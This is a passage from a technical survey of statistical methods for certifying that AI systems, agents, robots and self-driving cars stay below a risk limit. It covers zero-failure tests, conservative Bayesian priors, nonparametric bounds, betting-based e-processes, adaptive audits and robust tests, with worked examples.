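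To narrow this range, Bhardwaj and colleagues add data on steps performed together. They list all $2^m$ patterns of success and failure and give each an unknown probability. These probabilities must match the measured success rates for single steps, pairs and possibly triples, within exact confidence intervals. A linear program, a standard method of optimisation, then finds the lowest and highest probabilities of complete success that satisfy these constraints. The true distribution satisfies them whenever every interval contains the true rate, so the guarantee requires independent tasks but allows the steps within a task to depend on each other.

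They tried this on four agents that had each worked on the same 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of them.

| Data used | Range if the measured rates were exact | Certified range at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps and pairs | 50.8% to 55.7% | 24.6% to 60.9% |
| Single steps, pairs and triples | 52.7% to 53.4% | 41.2% to 59.6% |

Adding triples raised the lower end by 16.6 percentage points but lowered the upper end by only 1.3, so it would have helped someone testing a dangerous task much less.

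Fitting a model of the dependence instead brings back the problem of a wrong risk model. In a simulation with three steps, each step succeeded 60% of the time, and both steps in any pair succeeded 46.5% of the time. A standard model, the one-factor Gaussian copula, puts the probability that all three succeed at 39.2%, but other distributions with the same single-step and pair rates give anything from 33.0% to 46.5%. When the truth was 33.0%, the fitted model's nominal 95% lower bound was correct in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks and in 1% with 2,000, while the linear program's bound was correct in all of them. For a tester of a dangerous task, the problem is the opposite case, where the model's estimate is too low. If the truth is 46.5% and the risk limit is 45%, a tester who relies on the fitted model will almost certainly issue a false certificate once she has enough data (worked example).

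The linear program has costs of its own. The number of patterns doubles with each extra step, which makes a task with 50 steps impractical. The certificate also covers only the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents that were tested. And the method does not make a clean sheet more informative. If no step ever succeeded, the data still allow a rare hidden factor that makes all the steps succeed together, so the upper bound cannot be lower than the one from counting complete runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues themselves recommend direct counting when a tester can observe the whole sequence. (For continuous monitoring, they use an e-process.)

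Even a few runs of the steps together can reveal what single-step tests cannot. In 29 joint runs of the hidden-factor example, the unsafe agent has a 95% chance of completing both steps at least once, compared with 25% for the independent agent (worked example).

If a hidden factor can last for a whole campaign, each campaign counts as one trial. To certify at the 2.5% level that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within a budget of 169 attempts, a tester would need 368 independent campaigns in which the agent never completes it. That is about 62,000 attempts, compared with the 40 in the clean sheet (worked example). She would need no assumptions about reset rules, routes or dependence between steps, but the campaigns would have to match those in deployment.

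## Self-driving cars and the choice of prior

Direct counting needs few assumptions, but it can take impractically long for rare harms. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. US roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With that rate as the risk limit, the zero-failure test requires 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

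The required distance grows if deaths occur. If the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human rate, they need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of certification and about 11 billion for an 80% chance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths before the cars go on sale. A fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks (worked example), but by then the cars are already in wide use.

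### Why the prior matters when nothing fails

A developer usually knows something about a car before it reaches public roads, from simulations, design reviews and tests of its parts, and Bayesian inference can use that knowledge. An assessor expresses her beliefs about the failure rate $x$ as a probability distribution, the prior. After $n$ trials with $k$ failures, she multiplies the prior at each rate by $x^k(1-x)^{n-k}$, which is proportional to the probability of that record, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. Her posterior confidence is the probability that this new distribution gives to rates at or below a required rate $p$. The prior is part of the risk model, along with the assumption of independent trials.

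Test data with many failures usually outweigh the prior, but data with no failures do not. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and she needs to show that it is at most 1 in 1,000. Her stated belief doesn't determine how to spread the other 20% over higher rates. If she puts it all on a rate of 1 in 100, 1,000 clean trials raise her confidence that the system meets the requirement to 99.999%. If she puts it all on a rate barely above 1 in 1,000, the same trials raise her confidence only to 91%.

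Assessors often choose a full prior because it is mathematically convenient. Zhao, Robu and colleagues warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that this adds unjustified assumptions, to which the conclusion is very sensitive when there are few or no failures. Even a uniform prior, which looks neutral because it spreads belief evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, gives a new car only about one chance in 92 million of being as safe as a human driver (worked example).

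### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that she can defend. She then reports the lowest posterior confidence given by any prior consistent with those beliefs. Bishop and colleagues introduced the approach in 2011 for systems with no recorded failures, and Zhao and colleagues extended it to records that include failures.

In the simplest case, the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, an engineering goal stricter than the requirement $p$. If $F$ is her prior, her confidence after $n$ clean trials is $G/(G+B)$, where

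$$G=\int_{x\le p}(1-x)^n\,dF(x),\qquad B=\int_{x>p}(1-x)^n\,dF(x).$$

The lowest confidence comes from making $G$ as small and $B$ as large as her beliefs allow. A share $\theta$ of the prior lies at or below $\varepsilon$, where a clean record is least likely at $\varepsilon$ itself, so $G$ is at least $\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The remaining $1-\theta$ does most damage just above $p$. Any lower, it would support the claim, and any higher, it would make the clean record less likely. Her posterior confidence is therefore at least

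$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Each clean trial multiplies the odds in favour of the system by $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-p)$. With $\theta=0.8$, $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $p=0.001$, confidence is 91% after 1,000 clean trials and 98% after 3,000. It reaches 95% after 1,731 trials, whereas the zero-failure test needs 2,995 (worked example).

If $\varepsilon$ equals $p$, that factor is 1 and the odds never change. An assessor who starts out 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.001, and wants to certify that limit, is still only 80% sure after a million clean trials. Her belief is consistent with both a good system that fails at a rate of exactly 0.001 and a bad one that fails very slightly more often, and no practical amount of testing can tell them apart. A requirement $p$ only slightly above the goal $\varepsilon$ is also hard to meet. With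 $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $p=0.00011$, she needs about 156,000 clean trials, compared with about 27,000 for the zero-failure test (worked example). If $p$ is below $\varepsilon$, the method gives no confidence at all.

She can improve these results by justifying more detailed beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the partial beliefs approach a full prior, much as a contamination neighbourhood (all distributions within a stated distance of an assumed one) can shrink to a single distribution.

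The least favourable prior also depends on the question. After 3,000 failure-free trials in the example, the prior that gives the highest expected failure rate puts the doubtful 20% near a rate of 0.0005. That rate meets the requirement of 0.001, so an assessor who reused this prior to calculate her confidence that the requirement is met would get 100% instead of 98% (worked example). Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that reusing a prior in this way always gives an overly optimistic result.

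### Results for road testing

Zhao and colleagues imagined a company aiming for a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If she starts out 10% confident, she needs 476 million miles. If she starts out about 49% confident, she needs 275 million, the same as in the zero-failure test (worked example).

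The saving depends on a strong belief about a car that has not yet driven on public roads, since the goal amounts to one death in about 9 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief partly on a simple backup system that can stop the car safely. If the backup does not use machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods and compare it with the record of similar systems. They accept that supporting such a strong belief still needs research.

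A single death can greatly increase the distance required by the conservative method. The assessor must also state the lowest death rate she considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at $10^{-15}$ per mile to allow for events such as a burst tyre. For a requirement of $4.12\times10^{-9}$ and a prior confidence of 90%, she needs 3.88 billion miles with one death, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The least favourable prior assigns a good car the lowest possible rate, at which a death is almost inconceivable, so one death is strong evidence that the car is bad. If she raised that lowest rate to $10^{-12}$, she would need about 2.2 billion miles. If she allowed a rate of zero, no distance would be enough (worked example).

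Zhao and colleagues also list a classical figure of 243 million miles for one death, but it is not comparable because it only requires a normal approximation to put the rate below the human one, which is a much looser requirement. An exact classical test of the stricter requirement takes about 1.15 billion miles, as does the uniform prior (worked example).

### What 95% confidence means

A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would complete the 69 million miles without a death 47% of the time, so a posterior confidence of 95% does not limit false certification to 5%. A regulator who wants to certify such a car at most 5% of the time still needs 275 million miles, whatever the prior.

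The 95% instead applies to the cars that pass, and it depends on the prior belief. Suppose 1,000 car designs each drive 69 million miles and, as the assessor believed, 900 meet the goal and 100 are exactly as dangerous as a human driver. About 893 good designs and 47 bad ones pass, so 5% of the certificates are false. If only 500 designs meet the goal, about 496 good designs and 235 bad ones pass, so 32% of the certificates are false. The least favourable prior protects the assessor against the details she left out of her prior, but not against an error in the belief she stated.

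As clean trials accumulate, a mistake in $\theta$ has less effect on the final confidence. In the earlier example with a requirement of 0.001, suppose the evidence justified a prior confidence of only 50% instead of 80%. The correct confidence is then 71% instead of 91% after 1,000 trials, and 94% instead of 98% after 3,000. The stated odds are always four times too high, and it would take about 1,540 extra clean trials to offset this (worked example). But if the assessor starts out certain that the system meets the goal, no record of any length can change her mind.

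The guarantee also covers only the choice of prior, so the answer can still be too optimistic if the model of how failures arise is wrong. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2026) criticises assessments that give a car a single failure rate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports that Popov compared the single-rate conservative method with a model that separates the car's operating modes, and that the single-rate answers were not always more cautious.

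### New software and new cities

Developers update their cars during testing, so part of the record may come from an older version. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state how confident she is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and she was 90% confident that it met the goal. If she is certain that the new version is no worse, she reaches 95% confidence without further testing. If she is 99% certain, the new version must drive another 19 million miles, and if she is 80% certain, about 170 million. The same calculation applies when a car moves to another city.

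At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did because the assessor has no direct belief that it meets the goal, only a belief about how it compares with the old version. A longer record for the old version at first reduces the miles the new one needs but eventually increases them, because a very long clean record is also consistent with the old version being almost perfect and the new one being much worse.

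### Errors in operational records

Zhao and colleagues advise against measuring safety by disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from the car, even though deaths are too rare to provide a quick measure. A nervous driver may take over needlessly, and the record omits any danger that neither the driver nor the car noticed. As the car improves, the driver may also pay less attention, which lowers the number of disengagements without preventing accidents. A falling trend also does not establish that the latest software is safe, because one update can raise the failure rate before any new failures appear in the record.

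In an August 2026 preprint, Salako and Muhammad examine records that count failures without giving their type. Their example is a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a car's planned manoeuvre. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the record shows no failures, the lack of information about type does not change the conservative answer.

After one failure, recording its type can greatly change the assessor's conclusion. Suppose she sets a lowest possible value only for the monitor's total failure rate. If the record omits the type of failure, enough further successes will restore her confidence. If it includes the type, her confidence drops to zero and never recovers, because her beliefs allow for a good monitor that never makes that kind of mistake. The difference remains large even if she sets a lowest possible rate of $10^{-15}$ for each type. In one case,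 a monitor that failed after about $9\times10^{11}$ successes needed about $10^{13}$ more to restore confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis that ignored the types would require.

An assessor who ignores the types may therefore think she is being cautious when she is not. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every way of dividing the recorded failures between the two types, and using the lowest result. Their figures come from illustrative scenarios, not a real monitor's record, and their model does not cover mislabelled or unlogged failures.

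A clean record can be weaker evidence of safety if the log misses some failures. In the example with a requirement of 0.001, suppose each failure has only a 50% chance of being logged. The assessor's confidence should then be 86% instead of 91% after 1,000 clean entries, and 94% instead of 98% after 3,000. More data still helps, but each entry provides about half as much evidence. If a bad system's failures might never reach the log, her confidence should fall as clean entries accumulate, from 80% at the start to about 75% after 3,000 (worked example). The reason is the same as in Salako and Zhao's analysis of correlated trials.

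## Tests that assume no parametric model

A tester who cannot justify assuming a normal curve, a straight tail or a prior can use a nonparametric test, which does not assume any family of distributions. She gives each trial a loss between 0 and 1. The loss can be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, or it can be a reviewer's grade of how harmful the answer is. The risk is the expected loss. She certifies the system if losses as low as the observed ones would be improbable under every distribution with a risk at or above the limit. She still needs to know the range of the losses and to run trials that represent deployment.

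### Three bounds for a fixed number of trials

For pass-or-fail results, the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound. After $k$ failures in $n$ independent trials, it puts the failure rate at no more than $p_U$, the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\alpha .$$

If the true failure rate is above $p_U$, the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures is below $\alpha$. The tester certifies the system if $p_U$ is below the limit. With no failures, $p_U=1-\alpha^{1/n}$, which gives the zero-failure test. The binomial distribution is strictly a parametric model, but the number of failures must follow it if the trials are independent draws from one population.

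Hoeffding's inequality, which gRoMA also uses, covers losses that take any value between 0 and 1. The tester certifies if the average loss $\bar X$ satisfies

$$\bar X+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}\le p_0 .$$

At a limit of 1% and a level of 5%, this takes 14,979 trials even if every loss is zero. The inequality requires so many trials because it allows for a variance of 1/4, the largest possible in this range, whereas losses that average 1% have a variance of at most 0.0099. The required number of trials also grows as $1/p_0^2$ instead of $1/p_0$. At a limit of 0.1%, it is about 1.5 million, compared with 2,995 for the zero-failure test (worked example).

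The Hoeffding–Bentkus test avoids most of this waste. For an average loss below the limit, its p-value is

$$\min\Big\{e^{-n\,h(\bar X,\,p_0)},\;\; e\cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p_0)\le\lceil n\bar X\rceil\big)\Big\},$$

where $h(a,b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two pass-or-fail distributions with failure rates $a$ and $b$. The second expression is the Clopper–Pearson probability multiplied by $e\approx2.72$, to allow for losses between 0 and 1. As Kotte (2026) notes in a June 2026 preprint, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, this test is never weaker than Hoeffding's.

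The table compares the three for pass-or-fail results at a limit of 1% and a level of 5% (worked example).

| Failures observed | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding–Bentkus | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 trials | 299 | 14,979 |
| 1 | 473 | 573 | about 15,200 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 1,213 | about 16,000 |
| 10 | 1,693 | 1,895 | about 16,900 |

A fourth option, the empirical Bernstein bound, uses the sample variance instead of the worst-case variance. It needs 862 trials when every loss is zero, because it adds a fixed allowance for error in the estimated variance (worked example).

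### Choosing a setting with Learn-then-Test

A developer often wants to choose a safe setting for a system, such as how confident it must be before it acts. If she tests many settings and keeps one that passes, it may be an unsafe setting that passed by chance. Learn-then-Test, a framework that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests a separate null hypothesis for each setting and uses a multiple-testing procedure to limit the chance of certifying any unsafe one.

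One such procedure tests the settings in a fixed order, usually from the most cautious to the least, and stops at the first that fails. Each test can use the full 5% level, because the procedure can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The p-values can come from any of the bounds above.

Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, applied this framework to gallbladder surgery. Their system watches a video and confirms, before the surgeon places the first clip, that the anatomy is clearly visible. Three experts rated each video. With a threshold calibrated to keep the average rate of false confirmations at 10%, the system wrongly confirmed 8 of 39 disputed test videos, in which one expert had judged the view sufficient and the majority had not. They then used Learn-then-Test to choose a threshold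 that passed a separate test for the disputed videos and for several other groups. With that threshold, the system wrongly confirmed 2 of the 39, but the share of good views it confirmed on time fell from 35% to 10%.

Two out of 39 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 15% at the 5% significance level, so the test videos alone do not establish the 10% limit. Each protected group also needs enough calibration data. Xiang and colleagues calculate that, at a 10% significance level, each group needs at least 22 videos for a 10% limit and 45 for a 5% limit, even with no false confirmations.

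### PROSAC and adversarial changes to images

When an attacker chooses an attack's settings, the tester needs a guarantee that covers all of them. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) certifies image classifiers against attacks that alter an image slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. The tester fixes the type of attack and its budget, the largest change it may make to an image, but the attacker can vary other settings, such as the number of steps the attack takes. The null hypothesis is that at least one setting produces a risk above the limit.

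For each setting $\lambda$, the tester attacks a sample of images and calculates a Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, $p(\lambda)$. She certifies the classifier only if the largest of these,

$$p^*=\max_\lambda p(\lambda),$$

is at most 5%. She doesn't need to correct for the number of settings. If one of them is unsafe, she can certify only if that setting's own p-value is at most 5%, which has a probability of at most 5%.

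Trying every setting takes too long, so PROSAC uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from the settings already tried where the p-value is likely to be highest. The search may miss the worst setting, so the error guarantee requires a threshold stricter than 5%. The theorem gives the size of this adjustment only up to an unspecified constant, and the adjustment also depends on how smoothly the p-value varies between settings, which the tester does not know. In a comparison on one classifier and one attack with 100 combinations of settings, the search returned a p-value above the largest from a full grid, so its result was conservative in that case.

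The main experiments used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, nine classifiers and five attacks, with a limit of 10% and a significance level of 5%. A classifier passes if the worst attack setting succeeds on at most about 80 of the images (worked example). Larger classifiers were safer than smaller ones of the same design, and vision transformers were safer than ResNets, an older design that analyses an image through local filters. Training on attacked images generally made classifiers safer but less accurate on ordinary images.

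That loss of accuracy affects what the certificate means, because PROSAC counts a failure only if the classifier labelled the original image correctly. A classifier that mislabelled every original would have zero risk and pass, so a reader also needs to know its ordinary accuracy. The certificate covers only the attack and budget tested and gives no assurance against a stronger attack invented later.

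### Betting against the claim that a system is unsafe

All these bounds require the tester to fix the number of trials in advance. Testing by betting removes that requirement. The tester starts with a notional wealth of 1 and, before each trial, chooses a stake $\lambda_t$ between 0 and $1/(1-p_0)$, using only earlier results. After she observes the loss $X_t$, her wealth becomes

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\big[1+\lambda_t(p_0-X_t)\big].$$

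Her wealth rises when a loss is below the limit and falls when a loss is above it. Suppose the system's expected loss on every trial is at least $p_0$, whatever happened on earlier trials. Then each factor has an expected value of at most 1, as in R-AutoEval+, which multiplies factors of the same form, and her wealth is an e-process.

Ramdas and Wang explain factors of this kind as mixtures of two simpler bets. In certification, the tester puts part of her wealth on the boldest bet, which multiplies that part by $1/(1-p_0)$ after a clean trial and by zero after a failure. The other bet is to keep the rest in reserve.

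She certifies the system as soon as her wealth reaches 20. Ville's inequality says that this happens with probability at most 1/20 if the system is unsafe, however long she continues. For the proof, let $\tau$ be the first trial at which her wealth reaches 20, and suppose that she stops betting then, or at trial $n$ if she has not reached 20 by that point. No bet raises her expected wealth, so it is still at most 1 when she stops. Her wealth is at least 20 if she reached the target and never negative otherwise, and therefore

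$$1\;\ge\;E\big[W_{\min(\tau,n)}\big]\;\ge\;20\,P(\tau\le n).$$

This gives $P(\tau\le n)\le 1/20$ for every $n$. Letting $n$ grow without bound completes the proof.

At a limit of 1%, the largest stake the bettor can place is about 1.01. Her wealth then passes 20 after 299 clean trials, but a single failure leaves her with nothing and no way to recover. This bet is therefore equivalent to the zero-failure test. With a stake of 0.5, each clean trial multiplies her wealth by 1.005, so she needs 601 clean trials. A failure multiplies it by 0.505, so she can still recover. With one failure, she reaches 20 after 739 trials in total, whereas a fixed plan that allows one failure takes 473 (worked example).

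The smaller stake works better when a system is safe but not perfect. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, the boldest bet succeeds only 74% of the time, like the zero-failure test. A stake of 0.5 is certain to succeed eventually, after about 700 trials on average. At a true rate of 0.5%, it takes about 1,900 (worked example).

For pass-or-fail results, betting a constant stake is equivalent to running the sequential ratio test with a particular safe rate. A stake of 0.5 corresponds to a safe rate of 0.505%. The betting test also works for graded losses, for which the tester may have no likelihood, and she can change the stake as she learns.

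### Letting a simulator choose the stakes

Robot trials are expensive and simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator may be wrong. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, a short note from June 2026, use simulators only to choose the stakes. Each simulator in a bank predicts the mean and variance of the robot's results. After every real trial, the method gives more weight to the simulators whose predictions fitted best. The weighted mean $m$ and variance $v$ then determine the next stake. Written for a loss and a limit $p_0$, the formula is

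$$\lambda=\kappa\,\frac{p_0-m}{v+(p_0-m)^2},$$

where $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, controls how boldly the tester bets. To produce an interval instead of a single certificate, the method runs a separate bet against every candidate value of the mean and keeps the values it has not rejected.

The interval is valid as long as the tester fixes each stake before the real trial and the real trials are independent with the same mean. The simulators' predictions do not appear in the expected value of a factor, so a bad simulator reduces only the test's power, as a wrong alternative does in a likelihood ratio test. The weights are based on the assumption that the results are normally distributed, but the error rate is unaffected if that assumption is wrong.

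Suppose the limit $p_0$ is 1% and the true failure rate is 0.5%. For pass-or-fail results, if a simulator's predicted failure rate $m$ is correct, the stake that makes wealth grow fastest is $(p_0-m)/(p_0(1-p_0))$. A prediction of 0.5% gives a stake of about 0.51, and the tester then certifies the system after about 1,900 trials on average. A prediction of 0.1% gives a stake of 0.91, and she then certifies the system only about 51% of the time. A prediction of 2% gives her no reason to bet, so she never certifies it. None of these predictions can raise the false certification rate above 5% (worked example).

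The formula in the note approximates the stake that makes the tester's wealth grow fastest, but the stake it gives can be far too large when failures are rare. With the correct mean and variance in this example and $\kappa=1$, it gives a stake of 1.0. One failure then wipes out 99% of the tester's wealth, which tends to shrink over time even though the system is safe. Setting $\kappa$ to one half lowers the stake to 0.5, close to the best value (worked example). Capping the stake would also help.

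In their August 2026 preprint, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng prove a limit on how far the method's wealth can fall below that of a bettor who uses the true mean and variance in the formula. The limit depends mainly on how close the best simulator is to reality, and adding more simulators raises it only slightly. They tested the method on synthetic data, a humanoid robot following joystick commands, a four-legged robot struck by a pendulum, and a wheeled robot arm locating targets. The method's intervals were 51.6% narrower on average than those of other methods with valid coverage, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials.

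A deliberately biased bank of simulators still narrowed the intervals by 22.9% on average, but the reported spread was 60 percentage points, so some intervals probably widened. The experiments on the four-legged robot and the arm replayed earlier results and used synthetic simulators not built for those machines. The robot experiments measured quantities such as tracking error and success rates, and did not test the method on the very rare failures that a strict safety limit is meant to control.

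### Audits that search for weak spots

Auditors often choose the next case after seeing how the system handled the last one. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues apply betting to such audits in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, a May 2026 preprint. Because the auditor deliberately looks for hard cases, her results cannot be used to estimate the average risk. The researchers instead ask whether the system has a failure mode, meaning a subgroup that makes up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs and on which the average score falls below a threshold $q$.

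They set up two opposed null hypotheses:

- The model's null states that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it shows that the system has one.
- The auditor's null states that, from some point within a budget of $m$ trials, every subgroup the auditor selects scores below $q$. Rejecting it means that the system passes this audit.

The auditor can bet against both nulls at once without a correction, because they cannot both be true. She can reject the model's null at any time, but Zhou and colleagues prove that, before trial $m$, no valid test can pass a good system with probability above the significance level. An earlier pass would amount to a claim about subgroups she has not yet chosen. From trial $m$ onwards, she multiplies her wealth after each trial by the ratio of the result's probability at a success rate somewhat above $q$ to its probability at $q$.

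Passing the audit does not by itself certify the system, because the auditor's null is about her own search. If a failure mode exists and she never finds it, the system can pass without any statistical error. For a pass to certify the system, her strategy must also be asymptotically consistent, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the subgroups she selects eventually settle below $q$. As the budget grows, the two nulls then become exact opposites, and passing certifies that no failure mode exists. The theorem does not give the budget that a particular auditor needs.

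In the first experiment, the researchers simulated an AI system that answered difficult science questions from GPQA, and made it worse at chemistry. They ran each test 100 times, with the level and $\varepsilon$ both set to 5%. The most successful test for the adaptive auditor set its stakes from the data and allowed for an initial period before the auditor found the weak spot. An auditor who knew the weak spot in advance needed only 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who fixed their sampling plans beforehand often passed systems that had a failure mode.

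The second experiment audited a language model that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Its answers matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate for individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. With a threshold of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement without seeing the category labels, and the same test again had the most power.

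Such small samples are enough partly because the thresholds are lenient. A threshold of 83% allows failures on 17% of a subgroup's inputs, and the zero-failure test needs only 17 trials for a 17% failure limit, compared with 299 for a 1% limit (worked example). The definition also leaves out small groups, so with $\varepsilon$ at 5%, a system could fail every time for 1% of users and still not count as having a failure mode.

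### Systems that can decline to answer

A system that exceeds the risk limit when it answers every request may meet the limit if it declines the requests it is likely to get wrong. Conformal risk control sets a threshold on a confidence score, and the system answers only when the score reaches the threshold. Kotte studies a version that tries thresholds in order, as Learn-then-Test can, and limits the average loss over the answers the system gives.

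However well the threshold is chosen, the system must decline a minimum share of requests. Let $\mu$ be its average loss if it answered everything and $M$ the largest possible loss. Suppose that it answers a share $s$ with an average loss of at most $p_0$. The declined requests would have had an average loss of at most $M$, so $\mu\le s\,p_0+(1-s)M$, and therefore

$$1-s\;\ge\;\frac{\mu-p_0}{M-p_0}.$$

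If average loss on answered requests is limited to 10%, a model with 72 billion parameters and an average loss of 24% at finding names in text must decline at least 15.6% of requests. A model with 3 billion parameters and an average loss of 42% must decline at least 35.6%. More calibration data or a better bound cannot lower these minimums.

The floor is less of an obstacle for rare harms. A chatbot that gives harmful answers to 2% of requests could meet a 1% limit by declining about 1% of requests, but only if its score identified harmful answers perfectly (worked example). If the score were useless, declining requests would make the chatbot no safer unless it declined all of them.

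Kotte compared three tests across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, using six open-weight models and a 10% significance level. At limits of up to 20%, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 combinations, the empirical Bernstein bound 72 and a betting test 80. No certified system exceeded its limit on the held-out test data. This order is plausible because, with no losses and a limit of 10%, the Hoeffding bound as Kotte uses it needs 150 answers to certify a system, while Bernstein needs 71. The betting test needs at least 49 because it caps the stake at 0.5, and the zero-failure test needs 22 (worked example). At a limit of 30%, however, Hoeffding certified 42 combinations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35.

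When Kotte calibrated the threshold on one dataset and used the system on another, the loss exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold as answers came in did not reduce that number. A betting monitor that received the correct answer to every request, including those the system declined, kept the loss within the limit in all 16 cases. On other data, where the limit was achievable, the monitor still let the system answer 65% to 97% of requests.

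A deployed system usually gets feedback only on answers it gives. Kotte proves that no monitor that relies only on this feedback can both guarantee the limit under arbitrary changes in the data and let the system answer some requests. Such a monitor has no evidence about current requests until it has already let the system answer some of them.

### What these tests still assume

A test of average loss that assumes no parametric model needs a maximum loss that the tester knows in advance. Suppose a regulator limits the average cost of a system's errors to $1 per use, and one use in a million causes $10 million of damage. The average cost is $10, but 1,000 uses have a 99.9% chance of including no such event (worked example). A known maximum loss limits how much an unseen event can add to the average. A range estimated from the observed scores, as in the gRoMA experiment, does not provide that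 maximum.

Like the sequential ratio test, betting requires the null to hold conditionally on the past, so a high long-run average loss is not enough. If a system fails 0.1% of the time in its first month and 3% afterwards, a tester who makes the boldest bet during the first month has a 74% chance of certifying it (worked example). Drawing each trial at random from the whole period would satisfy the condition, but she can't draw from months that haven't happened yet.

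Data that people or models have already processed can break the condition less visibly. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* examines alignment methods that rely on inferred feedback or learned evaluators, and finds that such proxy data can introduce dependencies that violate a certificate's assumptions. A system may then appear certified while it breaks its safety constraints.

Finally, the trials must come from the deployment distribution, because even an anytime-valid test on laboratory prompts certifies only the risk on laboratory prompts.

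### The price of having no model

Certifying at the 5% level that a system's failure rate is below $p_0$ takes about $3/p_0$ trials, even when nothing fails. No analysis of ordinary trials can reduce this number, because a system exactly at the limit that happens not to fail produces the same results as a perfect system. Normality checks cannot rule out a rare failing group for the same reason. Any test that always certifies a perfect system, whether fixed or sequential, therefore needs at least as many trials as the zero-failure test. Better stakes or simulators can bring the number of trials closer to this minimum but not below it. To certify with fewer, a tester has to sample where failures are more common and correct for doing so, as in importance sampling, or assume something about the failures she has not seen.

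## Tests that tolerate a stated amount of model error

A tester who thinks her risk model is nearly right can keep it and state in advance an allowance $\varepsilon$ for how far the true distribution may be from the model. The test must then limit the probability of false certification under every unsafe distribution in the model and every distribution within $\varepsilon$ of one.

The idea comes from a 1965 paper by Peter Huber. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, describe the two contamination neighbourhoods that he drew around an assumed distribution $P$. The first contains every mixture

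$$Q=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon H,$$

where $H$ can be any distribution at all. The second contains every $Q$ whose total variation distance from $P$ is at most $\varepsilon$, meaning that $P$ and $Q$ never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in the probability they give to an event. The second neighbourhood includes the first and is larger.

### Failures that go unrecorded

Suppose the risk limit is 1%, and the log may misrecord the outcome of up to 0.5% of trials. A system exactly at the limit could then have a recorded failure rate of only 0.5%. The zero-failure test has to rule out that lower rate, so it needs

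$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\big(1-(p_0-\varepsilon)\big)}=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.995}\approx 597.6,$$

or 598 clean trials instead of 299 (worked example).

The kind of error matters as well as its size. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, preprint, May 2026) compares Huber's two neighbourhoods with a third, in which an adversary can only delete records. The table applies all three to the worked example, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.5%.

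| What the error does | Lowest recorded failure rate for a system at the limit | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 299 |
| Replaces records without regard to their outcome | 0.995% | 300 |
| Deletes chosen records | 0.505% | 592 |
| Changes chosen records | 0.5% | 598 |

Random replacement is almost harmless because it hides only one failure in 200, but an error that affects only failures can hide half of them. The faulty log described earlier had this kind of error and dropped one failure in ten. An allowance of 0.1 percentage points would have covered it, but the test would then have required 332 clean trials.

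As the allowance approaches the limit, the number of clean trials needed rises steeply, to 2,995 at 0.9 percentage points and 29,956 at 0.99. At 1 percentage point, no amount of data can certify the system, because an unsafe system could run forever without a recorded failure.

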